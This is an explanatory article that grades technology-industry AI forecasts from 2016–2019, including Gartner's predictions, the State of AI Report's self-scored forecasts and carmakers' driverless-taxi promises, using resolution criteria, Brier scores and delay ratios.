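# How late-2010s technology industry predictions about AI turned out

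## What did companies and think tanks forecast about AI in 2016–2019, and how can it be graded?

Between 2016 and 2019, technology companies, research laboratories, market analysts, consultancies and think tanks published many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), covering driverless cars, voice assistants, jobs, economic output and regulation. They often gave a year for their predictions. As of December 2026, many of those years have passed, so readers can check the forecasts against events. Grading them fairly requires some rules, because few of the forecasters wrote with later grading in mind.

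Optimism about AI in this period had a real basis. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had driven most of the field's progress since 2012. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a seventeen-member panel for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, reported that computers could for the first time beat people at some narrowly defined image classification tasks. Speech recognition had become good enough for phones and kitchen speakers, and Google said that 20% of its mobile searches were spoken. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had just beaten a human champion at the board game Go, and Google's driverless test cars had covered more than 1.5 million miles.

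None of these systems could do another's task. The panel knew of no "general purpose" AI and reckoned that each application took years of specialised work. Conversation was a particular weakness. Ram, Prasad and colleagues at Amazon wrote in *Conversational AI* (2018) that assistants such as Alexa and Siri had concentrated on short requests, like playing a song or looking something up, and were "still a long way" from everyday conversation. Amazon had set up a university competition, the Alexa Prize, for a "socialbot" that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation with a person for 20 minutes. According to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), the winner of the 2017 final averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds. The 2018 winner managed 9 minutes 59 seconds, though before a larger set of judges.

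### Who was forecasting, and what they gained

Carmakers and smart-speaker companies that named a launch year were addressing customers, shareholders and the engineers they hoped to hire. AI laboratories had less to sell in those years, but they needed money and researchers, and predicting that powerful machines would arrive soon helped them attract both. Analyst firms such as Gartner sold their research to managers who needed a number for next year's plan. Consultancies estimated how much work machines would take over, then sold advice on preparing for it. Think tanks and academic panels wanted governments to listen to them. Researchers who answered surveys gained almost nothing from doing so, which gave them less reason to exaggerate but also less reason to think hard about their answers.

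Few of these forecasters stood to gain much from being right. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many long-range forecasting exercises had no concrete plan for checking the results. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies had ever gone back to check them. In *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), a consulting futurist admits that when a client asks about past results, the first response is often to steer the conversation away from accuracy, since the aim is to get clients to think differently. That is one consultant, writing some years before the period, and product companies do face a rougher test, because customers notice when a promised car doesn't arrive. The committee behind the Stanford panel was also an exception, as it hoped that later readers would learn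 from the report's "failures and successes" as a prediction.

### Forecasts, targets and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, a target is something an organisation means to do, and a scenario describes what would follow if certain assumptions held. People often confuse the three. The Alexa Prize's 20-minute conversation was a target, but Ram and colleagues made a forecast when they added that they expected it to take "multiple years". The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel described a scenario when it warned that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, it would make missteps that slowed the technology or drove it underground. That warning can be graded only if society did react that way.

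The verb in a company announcement usually determines whether it is a target or a forecast. "We aim to sell a driverless car by 2020" is a target, while "Driverless cars will be on sale by 2020" is a forecast, regardless of who says it. Missing a target is a disappointment rather than a false prediction.

Forecasts can be divided further into capability and deployment forecasts, and confusing these two does more damage. A capability forecast is about what a machine will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it. A deployment forecast is about use at some stated scale, or about an effect on the world. The Stanford panel made both kinds in its pages on transport. Its capability forecast was that sensing algorithms would reach super-human performance at the tasks driving requires "in the near future", and its deployment forecast was that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace".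 *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) gives a clear example of the difference. Open Philanthropy commissioned this study of several hundred old predictions. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. A single working prototype can settle a capability forecast, while a deployment forecast also depends on cost, the law and whether people want the product.

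### The grading rules

Grading a forecast starts with the forecaster's own words, their date and the text around them. Some of the best-known failed predictions about AI are unreliable as quotations. Muehlhauser (2016) traced a number of them to their sources. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers complained that the reporter had invented quotations. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. That was much too bold, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and in services that depend on meeting face to face, so he was not predicting that they would have nothing left to do.

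The grader next needs a resolution criterion, an observable test of whether a prediction came true. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) write in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecast commonly has little value unless the thing it predicts is well specified and can be evaluated unambiguously. The term "self-driving car" is too vague for this. The Stanford panel wrote in 2016 that Tesla had "widely released self-driving capability", then explained that drivers had to stay engaged and take over if something went wrong. By one reading of the term, a prediction of self-driving cars had already come true. A usable criterion is SAE Level 4, the engineering term for a car that drives itself within set areas or conditions without a human ready to take over. If a forecaster gave no criterion, the grader has to supply one, and should do so before looking up the outcome.

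*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the field still lacks standard question formats and resolution criteria, and recommends testing forecasters on milestones six to 24 months away.

Five grades cover the cases.

| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The event happened as worded, by the date | Flying cars will exist by 2010 |
| Partly right | One part of a compound claim came true by the date, or a number came close | Mullins's solar cells: 40% efficiency forecast for 2005, 36% achieved |
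| Wrong | The date passed and the event had not happened | Flying cars will be commonplace by 2010 |
| Not gradable | Reasonable readings give different verdicts, or nobody has the data | Autonomous transportation will "soon" be commonplace |
| Not yet due | The date lies ahead and the matter is still open | Flying vehicles and personal robots are likely in a typical North American city in 2030 |

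A deadline given as a year means 31 December of that year. A "by 2020" forecast is still right if the event comes early, and a forecast that something will not happen before 2030 is wrong as soon as it does. Mullins allowed a margin of 30% of the forecast's length on either side, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still succeed. The rule here is stricter because lateness is measured separately below.

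Vague wording is the most common obstacle to grading forecasts. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Wide access could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and each reading puts the event in a different decade. He notes that a vague forecast can still be graded if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict. The Stanford panel's "soon" fails this test because a reader who takes it to mean five years can grade the forecast today, while one who takes it to mean 2030, the report's own horizon, has to wait.

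Graders also need to interpret vague terms consistently. Mullins kept a fixed dictionary of such terms so that a word would mean the same thing whether or not the analyst liked the forecast. Even so, of the forecasts whose outcomes the team could establish, 41% needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation and only 22% needed none. The team could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were specific enough to assess, because it ran short of time or good evidence for the rest.

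A forecaster's record should show the share of predictions that can't be graded alongside the share that were correct, because a forecaster who makes only vague predictions can never be marked wrong.

Forecasts also become hard to grade when terms are redefined after the fact. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel described the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling something AI once people are used to it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics dismissed it as "brute force" and not real intelligence. The audit in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that new versions of benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, did not always keep the old scale, and that testing procedures changed as well. A forecast of "90% on test X" may then have no clear outcome. The remedy is to grade each forecast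 by what its words meant on the day it was published. A milestone then still counts even if it has come to look easy, and a company that puts the old name on a lesser product has not kept its promise.

### Scoring probabilities

A grade of right or wrong ignores confidence. As Muehlhauser points out, a forecaster who gets half of a set of predictions right has done badly if the stated confidence was 90% and very well if it was 50%. For forecasts that come with a probability there is a standard measure, the Brier score, after the US Weather Bureau meteorologist who proposed it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used a scale from 0 to 2. The simpler version for yes-or-no events, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, runs from 0 to 1:

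$$B = \frac{(p_1 - x_1)^2 + (p_2 - x_2)^2 + \dots + (p_n - x_n)^2}{n}$$

Here B is the Brier score, n is the number of forecasts, each p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the matching x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

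Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes an event is 70% likely. Announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Announcing 100% gives 0.30, and announcing 50% gives 0.25. Brier wanted this because he had watched forecasters hedge to suit the scoring system instead of saying what they thought.

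A forecasting score means little without something to compare it to. Between December 2018 and December 2019, the forecasting site Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks the field, ran a tournament on AI questions that drew 2,700 predictions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives the average Brier score by then as 0.146, "notably better than an uninformed forecaster". That may be true, but if only 18% of the events had happened, someone who knew that rate and answered "18%" every time would have scored about 0.148 without knowing anything about the individual questions. Many of the questions were also still open.

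Most company forecasts gave no probability, and reading "will" as 100% would attribute to forecasters a certainty they didn't state. The Brier score, which requires probabilities, is therefore useful mainly for tournaments and for surveys such as the one AI researchers answered in 2016.

### Measuring lateness

For forecasts with a date, the delay ratio is the time an event took divided by the time the forecast allowed:

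$$\text{delay ratio} = \frac{\text{year it happened} - \text{year of the forecast}}{\text{year forecast} - \text{year of the forecast}}$$

A forecast's timing can be graded by dividing the number of years the event took by the number predicted. A 2016 forecast for 2021 that comes true in 2026 took ten years instead of five, a ratio of 2. A ratio below 1 means the event came early. Muehlhauser records that in 1957 Simon predicted a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. If Deep Blue's win counts, it took forty, a ratio of 4. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig correctly predicted 1997 by extending the trend in chess programs' ratings in 1995. Their forecast has a ratio of 1, but they had the advantage of making it 38 years after Simon's.

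The ratio exaggerates small slips on short forecasts. A product that arrives two years late scores 3 if it was promised within one year, but 1.1 if it was forecast to take twenty, so graders should also report the number of years late.

If an event has still not happened, its ratio can only be given as a minimum. If the 2021 forecast above remains unfulfilled at the end of 2026, its ratio is "at least 2", and that minimum rises by 0.2 with every further year, though the event may never happen. Leaving such cases out would be a serious mistake, because they are the worst misses, and an average without them makes forecasters look more accurate about timing than they were. The time elapsed so far also limits how high a ratio can be. A 2016 forecast for 2025 cannot show a ratio above about 1.1 by the end of 2026, however wrong it eventually proves, so low ratios on long forecasts may only reflect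 how little time has passed since the predicted date.

### Why remembered predictions mislead

Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about whether people can foresee technology are anecdotal, with believers listing a few forecasts that look prescient and doubters listing a few that failed badly. Either side could cite the chess pair. *How accurate are your forecasts* also points out that anyone who makes enough predictions will eventually get one right by luck, and will then tend not to mention the dozens that failed.

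Grading everything a source predicted on one occasion can give a different result from grading selected predictions. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. Fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct. Judging Kahn and Wiener only by their computing forecasts would therefore overstate their overall accuracy, while leaving those forecasts out would understate it.

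The counts in Mullins add up to 152 successes among 435 verified forecasts, or 35%, but success rates varied widely between the source documents. A NASA study from the 1970s got two thirds right, while a 1964 expert panel at the RAND Corporation got fewer than one in five. Mullins also found that long-term forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, although the famous failures suggest otherwise. This finding deserves some caution because it leaves out forecasts of events that never happened, which have no actual date to compare.

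A large collection of forecasts can be unrepresentative if its compilers gathered what was easy to find. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one widely used set on human-level AI came from the field's founders, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people who had answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. Graders can avoid this problem by choosing whom to grade before knowing how they did. An essayist at Cold Takes did this with science-fiction writers, choosing the genre's "Big Three" because they were famous for their stories rather than searching for the best or worst predictors.

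Grading of AI forecasts from 2016–2019 should start with complete lists, such as Gartner's, where they exist. Where nobody published a list, a well-known promise can show how a forecast went wrong, but not how often forecasts did. Even a complete list can score well because its forecasts were easy, like Muehlhauser's example that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years.

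## How accurate were complete published lists of predictions?

The analyst firm Gartner announced ten "top predictions" every October. Of the forty on its lists from 2016 to 2019, thirteen concern AI, bots, voice search or machine-made fakes: two from Gartner (2016), four from Gartner (2017), three from Gartner (2018) and four from Gartner (2019). This count excludes predictions that mention AI only in passing, such as one about addiction to online shopping. A fourteenth prediction, about bots and spouses, was in the 2016 presentation but not in the press release.

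| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 percent of web browsing sessions will be done without a screen" | 2016 | 2020 | Browsing stayed on phones and computers | Wrong |
| "The average person will have more conversations with bots than with their spouse" | 2016 | 2020 | No count of either; partly a joke | Not gradable |
| Algorithms "will positively alter the behavior of more than 1 billion global workers" | 2016 | 2020 | No test of "positively alter" | Not gradable |
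| "Early adopter brands" that redesign their websites for visual and voice search will raise online revenue by 30% | 2017 | 2021 | No list of brands, no starting year | Not gradable |
| AI-made fake content will outpace AI's ability to detect it | 2017 | 2020 | Best detector in a large contest judged about 65% of unseen videos correctly | Right |
| More than half of enterprises will spend more on bots and chatbots than on mobile apps | 2017 | 2021 | A chatbot inside an app falls on both sides | Not gradable |
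| AI will create 2.3 million jobs and eliminate 1.8 million | 2017 | 2020 | Official statistics do not record whether AI caused a job | Not gradable |
| 80% of AI projects "will remain alchemy, run by wizards" | 2018 | 2020 | No test of "alchemy" | Not gradable |
| 80% fewer missing people in mature markets than in 2018, due to face recognition | 2018 | 2023 | US reports fell by about 8% | Wrong |
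| 20 million fewer US emergency department visits, due to AI-enhanced virtual care | 2018 | 2023 | About 130 million in 2018, 155 million in 2022 | Wrong |
| The number of disabled people in work will triple | 2019 | 2023 | US share in work: about 19% in 2019, 22.5% in 2023 | Wrong |
| AI that identifies emotions "will influence more than half of the online advertisements you see" | 2019 | 2024 | No test of "influence" | Not gradable |
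| A self-regulating association will oversee AI designers in at least four G7 countries | 2019 | 2023 | No such profession-wide bodies in four of them | Wrong |
| "Up to 30%" of world news and video content will be authenticated by blockchain | 2019 | 2023 | Literally true even at zero | Not gradable |

That makes one right, five wrong and eight that nobody can grade.

Gartner's predictions about missing people, emergency visits and disabled workers can be checked against government counts, and all three were badly wrong. Gartner forecast that face recognition would help cut the number of missing people by 80% across all "mature markets" between 2018 and 2023. US police entered about 613,000 missing-person records in the FBI's national database in 2018 and about 563,000 in 2023, and an 80% fall could hardly happen with so little change in the largest of those markets. Face recognition was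 also unlikely to reduce the number of reports, because it may help police find a runaway teenager sooner, but only after somebody has reported the teenager missing. Faster searches ought to reduce the number of open cases instead, but that number rose from about 85,000 at the end of 2018 to more than 90,000 five years later.

Daryl Plummer, Gartner's chief of research, presented the emergency-visit forecast with a baseline of 130 million visits a year, according to *Top 10 Strategic Predictions for 2019 and Beyond* (Miller, 2018). Estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the total about 25 million higher by 2022. The forecast of a reduction of 20 million visits was therefore wrong if "reduction" has its ordinary meaning of fewer visits. Gartner could reply that visits would have risen even further without AI-enhanced care, but nobody can check that.

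The forecast that disabled employment would triple was wrong. The share of disabled Americans with a job rose by about three percentage points between 2019 and 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but tripling it would have put well over half of them in work.

The other two wrong grades depend more on interpretation. "Browsing session" is a loose term, but even if a grader counted every question put to a smart speaker, most of the world's internet users had no smart speaker in 2020, and those who did still had phones. Spoken searches on a phone wouldn't count, because a phone has a screen. Gartner expected employers to pay more for "certified personnel", which suggests that the self-regulating associations it predicted would be professional bodies with some authority over their members, like those for doctors or lawyers. Companies did form AI industry groups, and a grader who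 accepted those as associations would have to call the forecast ungradable.

Gartner's one correct forecast was that an existing situation would continue. Plummer said in the 2017 release that detection "currently lags behind" the making of fakes. Detection was still behind in 2020, when Facebook reported that the winning program in its contest to spot faked videos had judged only about 65% of unseen clips correctly.

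The ungradable forecasts have different flaws. Some depend on words with no measurable definition, such as "alchemy". The voice-search forecast applies its 30% gain only to "early adopter brands", which Gartner didn't name, and the pandemic pushed up online sales for almost everyone. The jobs forecast has precise numbers, but they come to a net gain of half a million jobs in a world with more than three billion workers, which is too small to detect in a year when the pandemic destroyed tens of millions of jobs. The blockchain forecast says "up to 30%", so it would be literally correct even if nobody had authenticated anything, though any reader would expect a good deal more.

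Press reports overstated some of these forecasts. The 2016 release gave the number of workers as "more than 1 billion", but CMO's *Gartner's 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond* and TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you'll talk more to machines than a spouse* reported "billions". TechCentral.ie also used the spouse forecast as its headline, although CMO described Plummer as speaking "somewhat tongue in cheek".

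### Gartner's own accuracy figures

Gartner rated itself far higher than these grades would suggest. At the 2016 event, it put the accuracy of its predictions since 2010 at 78%, according to IT World Canada. Two years later, Plummer put the figure at 85%. Miller reports that Plummer thought this was too high, because forecasters who make no mistakes "aren't trying hard enough".

If each AI forecast independently had a 78% chance of coming true, the chance of getting at most one right out of six would be about 1 in 400. Without the two grades that depend on interpretation, that chance rises to about 1 in 28. Even with full credit for all eight ungradable forecasts, Gartner would have nine right out of fourteen, or 64%. These figures cover only the AI forecasts. Gartner may have done better on its other predictions, some of which were cautious, such as that large companies' digital projects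 would take twice as long and cost twice as much as planned.

None of the press accounts explains how Gartner arrived at 78% or 85%, how many predictions it counted, or how it decided which were correct. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. Even if every new result were right, a running average would need at least 47 new results for every 100 old ones to rise from 78% to 85%. That could happen if many predictions came due in those two years and nearly all of them succeeded. The second figure could equally have covered a different set of years or used a different method.

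Timing could have raised the score too. In October 2016, many of the predictions Gartner had made since 2013 had not yet reached their deadlines, so a tally of finished cases would lean towards short-range forecasts. Or Gartner may have counted predictions that were still on course. It gave each prediction a "near-term flag", an earlier and smaller forecast meant to show which way things were heading. For the emergency-visit forecast, the flag was that a healthcare organisation would buy an AI coaching company by the end of 2019. That purchase could easily have happened without preventing any emergency visits.

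Gartner was more careful in its advice to clients than in its headline rate, telling them in the summary of *Top Strategic Predictions for 2019 and Beyond* to treat predictions with longer horizons as less likely to come true. Giving a probability for each prediction would have been better still, because clients could have seen how much less likely Gartner thought the five-year forecasts were and checked those estimates against the outcomes.

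When Tech Monitor looked into how analyst firms make their predictions, Gartner pointed to its "rigorous" peer review. Review by colleagues is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the predictions come true. An analyst at Forrester said the firm holds a post-mortem on its predictions every year, and it publishes reviews such as *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025). One head of IT told Tech Monitor he hadn't bought an analyst report in five years but would gladly subscribe to an independent review of what the big firms had got right and wrong.

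### The State of AI Report

A second complete list comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the report grades its own predictions in the following edition. It has graded 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

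Fourteen of these forecasts date from 2018 and 2019. The grades and reasons below are the forecasters' own and come from the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*.

| Forecast | Made | Published grade | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab in China makes a significant research breakthrough | 2018 | Hit | Wins in a video-recognition contest; very fast training of an image model |
| DeepMind succeeds at the video game StarCraft | 2018 | Hit | Its program beat a top player 5–0 |
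| Deep learning keeps dominating the discussion | 2018 | Partial | Yes, but unclear how to evaluate |
| A drug discovered with machine learning gets positive trial results | 2018 | Miss | Did not happen |
| US and Chinese firms buy European machine learning companies for over $5 billion in total | 2018 | Miss | Did not happen |
| An OECD government blocks a US or Chinese purchase of a leading machine learning company | 2018 | Miss | Did not happen |
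| Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms becomes part of the US–China trade war | 2018 | Miss | Did not happen |
| A major research institution stops publishing key work "due to geopolitical concerns" | 2018 | Hit | Two organisations withheld work |
| New language-technology start-ups raise over $100 million | 2019 | Hit | Well over that sum |
| Self-driving stays mostly in research; no company drives more than 15 million miles in 2019 | 2019 | Hit | All far below |
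| A large company outside big tech adopts privacy-preserving machine learning | 2019 | Hit | A consortium of drug companies |
| Universities set up undergraduate AI degrees | 2019 | Hit | Several did |
| A Google quantum computing breakthrough prompts at least five quantum machine learning start-ups | 2019 | Partial | Breakthrough, but only about four start-ups |
| A major AI company substantially changes how it governs itself | 2019 | Miss | "Business as usual" |

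The authors graded seven forecasts as hits, two as partial hits and five as misses, close to the rate for all 69. Two of those grades would change under the rules applied to Gartner. The deep learning forecast is not gradable, because the authors weren't sure how to evaluate it. The forecast about withheld research is only partly right, because one of the two cases was OpenAI's decision to hold back its language model GPT-2, and the company said it was worried about misuse by anyone, not rivalry between countries. With these changes, six of the thirteen gradable forecasts were right.

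The published reasons for later grades show the same leniency. A 2021 forecast required a small image-recognition model to match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The model that earned the "hit" scored 89.53%, against 90.88% for the best one, and had about a fifth of the parameters, so it met neither condition. A 2023 forecast that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten in the US chart, or a Spotify hit list, counted as a hit because one song had "already" done it and another had reached number 27 in Germany.

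The authors also promise never to edit a forecast's wording after publication. Yet according to a note on their scorecard, in the 2024 edition they broadened a forecast that a large AI company would acquire a chip company to "acquires or builds", then marked it as a hit. If those three grades became misses, the strict success rate would fall modestly, from 48% to 43%. Nobody can make the equivalent correction to Gartner's figures.

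The State of AI Report made clearer forecasts than Gartner, but their accuracy is hard to compare because the report looked one year ahead and Gartner looked two to five, about four on average. Most things stay as they are over one year, so a forecast of no change, like the self-driving one, is easier to get right and a forecast of change is harder. The State of AI Report attributes its misses more to timing than direction. Its chip forecast was due in 2019 but would have been right with Gartner's usual four years, since chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022.

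The two lists also contained different kinds of predictions. Most of the State of AI forecasts needed only one event to come true, such as a single lab doing well at a video game. Gartner's were mostly very ambitious forecasts about deployment, which required a large share of all browsing or all advertisements to change.

### How other technology forecasts have fared

Broader studies give some idea of the normal success rate for technology forecasts, though it depends heavily on the test. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied what makes these forecasts accurate in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of longer ones, with the same 30% margin for timing that Mullins used.

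Gartner's one in six is lower than 38%, but six forecasts are too few to show that it did worse than usual. A forecaster with a true success rate of 38% would get at most one of six right about a quarter of the time. Gartner's claimed 78% does look out of line, since it is roughly double the rate that Fye and colleagues found.

In their figures, forecasts of one to five years did about as well as those of six to ten. This may be partly because the scoring rule allows a smaller margin of error for shorter forecasts, with less than four months for a one-year forecast.

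Computing forecasts have a much better reputation, largely because of the 80% accuracy that Albright reported for the 1967 predictions. The eight experts behind that figure applied an easier test. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that the experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and an average of 2 or better counted as accurate. One of the best-rated forecasts, "pervasive business use of computers", gave no percentage and had 33 years to come true.

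Kott and Perconti found something similar in 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists gave the forecasts an average score of 0.76 out of 1, with 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. But a technology scored full marks if a tested system existed, was on sale, or was in experimental use anywhere in the developed world. Kott and Perconti chose this test because whether an army buys a technology depends on politics and wars as well as engineering.

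By that standard Gartner would have done well. Browsing without a screen was already possible in 2016, as Gartner pointed out, and so was recognising a face in a photograph. Most of the AI forecasts were wrong or impossible to grade because Gartner also predicted that a working technology would reach a certain share of the population or have a large effect. The 80% figure for computing is therefore a poor guide to how often forecasts like Gartner's come true.

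Other forecasters besides Gartner have been much more confident than their results justified. Kahn and Wiener, who made the 1967 predictions, wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of them, but about 45% came true. Muehlhauser finds this wording ambiguous but thinks they probably expected almost all of the predictions to come true.

Fye and colleagues also compared forecasting methods and found that forecasts based on expert judgement had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were better at predicting when events would happen. Gartner's press releases attach exact years and percentages to its analysts' views, but most show no trend or calculation that would explain figures such as the 30% and 2020 in its prediction about screenless browsing.

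## Did driverless cars arrive when their makers said they would?

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in American cities, but they arrived years later and on a much smaller scale than their makers forecast. These forecasts are easier to grade than Gartner's because most named a year and described something people could see on the street.

Ford's forecast was the most precise. In August 2016 Ford announced that in 2021 it would have a car in commercial operation with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. The car would work for a ride service within set areas, which would make it SAE Level 4. Ford also expected to mass-produce it, so a few prototypes would not have fulfilled the forecast. Ford called the plan an "ambitious goal" later in the announcement, but it also wrote that it "will have" the car, which makes the statement a forecast.

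A month later, John Zimmer made two bolder forecasts in *Lyft Co-Founder*. He expected driverless cars to provide most of Lyft's ride-hailing trips within five years, and private car ownership to all but end in major US cities by 2025.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. He called this a goal but expressed confidence in meeting it, so it is fair to judge it as a forecast. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million driverless Tesla taxis would be on the road in 2020. General Motors, which owned the driverless-car company Cruise, told investors in November 2017 to expect a large-scale commercial service in dense cities in 2019.

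Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In March 2018 Waymo said in *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) that it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguar I-PACE cars to its fleet "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips a day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said the cars would join the driverless fleet from 2020, with up to 20,000 built in the first two years of production. It also said Waymo would open a self-driving service to the public before the end of 2018.

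| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 | Grade | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | "a fully autonomous vehicle in commercial operation" | 2016 | 2021 | Ford closed the programme in 2022 | Wrong | At least 2 |
| Zimmer | Driverless fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | 2016 | 2021 | A few per cent at most | Wrong | At least 2 |
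| Zimmer | "private car ownership will all-but end in major U.S. cities" | 2016 | 2025 | Most households own a car in nearly every large city | Wrong | At least 1.1 |
| Musk | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2016 | 2017 | Tesla missed the date | Wrong | At least 10 |
| General Motors | Commercial service at scale in dense cities | 2017 | 2019 | Small service from 2022; GM stopped funding it in 2024 | Wrong | At least 4.5 |
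| Jaguar Land Rover | Waymo opens a self-driving service to the public "later this year" | 2018 | 2018 | Opened on time, but with a human at the wheel until 2020 | Partly right | About 3.3, counted in months |
| Waymo | "up to 20,000 I-PACEs", enough for "about a million trips in a typical day" | 2018 | 2022 | About 4,000 cars of all kinds and 70,000 to 90,000 trips a day | Not gradable as worded | At least 2, read as a plan |
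| Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | About 2,000 registered in Texas | Wrong | At least 7 |

Zimmer's forecast about car ownership was probably the furthest from what happened, and it has the lowest delay ratio only because its deadline is so recent. It also depended on Zimmer's other forecast. Zimmer argued in the essay that city-dwellers would give up their cars once driverless rides became cheaper than owning one, so the ownership forecast had little chance when the rides didn't arrive.

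### What became of the programmes

Ford invested in Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up, and in 2020 moved its launch date to 2022. In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen, the other main backer, closed Argo. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and turned to systems that assist a human driver, saying that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off. Because Ford stopped trying, its ratio of "at least 2" does not really measure delay.

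Cruise got further, opening driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in early 2022 and charging for them from that June. But GM had told investors to expect a service "at scale", and Cruise never had more than a few hundred cars on the road. If that small service counted as the promised launch, the ratio would be 2.5. In October 2023 a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged the person about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

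Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021, the year Zimmer had expected most Lyft rides to be driverless. Lyft provided more than 800 million rides in 2024, or about 16 million a week. Even if every Waymo trip in late 2026 had gone through Lyft's app, they would have equaled only 3% or 4% of that weekly total.

Tesla did not make its coast-to-coast drive in 2017. At the end of 2025, a Tesla customer crossed from Los Angeles to South Carolina without taking the wheel, but had to watch the road throughout and plug the car in to charge. Musk had said the car would even charge itself. If a lenient grader accepted the customer's trip, the ratio would still be 9.

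Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, so it did not yet meet the Level 4 criterion. Tesla began removing the monitors from some cars in January 2026, nearly seven years after Musk's forecast. By November 2026 it was running cars without a supervisor in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, but its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers. Texas had 1,958 registered Tesla robotaxis on 4 December, though some may not have been carrying passengers. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis depended on a software update that would turn customers' own cars into taxis. Tesla now says owners will be able to add their cars to the fleet in 2027.

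### The market leader's forecast

Ford, GM and Lyft all gave up, so they may have failed through impatience or bad management rather than by misjudging the technology. Waymo kept going with Alphabet's money and became the market leader, so its 2018 plan is the fairest test of whether the industry understood how long the work would take.

Strictly speaking, nobody can grade the plan, because "up to 20,000" sets no minimum, like the "up to 30%" in Gartner's blockchain forecast. The million trips described what such a fleet could do, and according to Fortune (2018), Waymo's chief executive at the time, John Krafcik, described them as theoretical. Still, a company that announces an order for up to 20,000 cars wants people to expect about that many, so it is reasonable to compare the plan with what happened.

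Waymo was open in 14 US cities in early September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), and in 15 by the end of October, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The best ride count comes from California, where companies must report to the state. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

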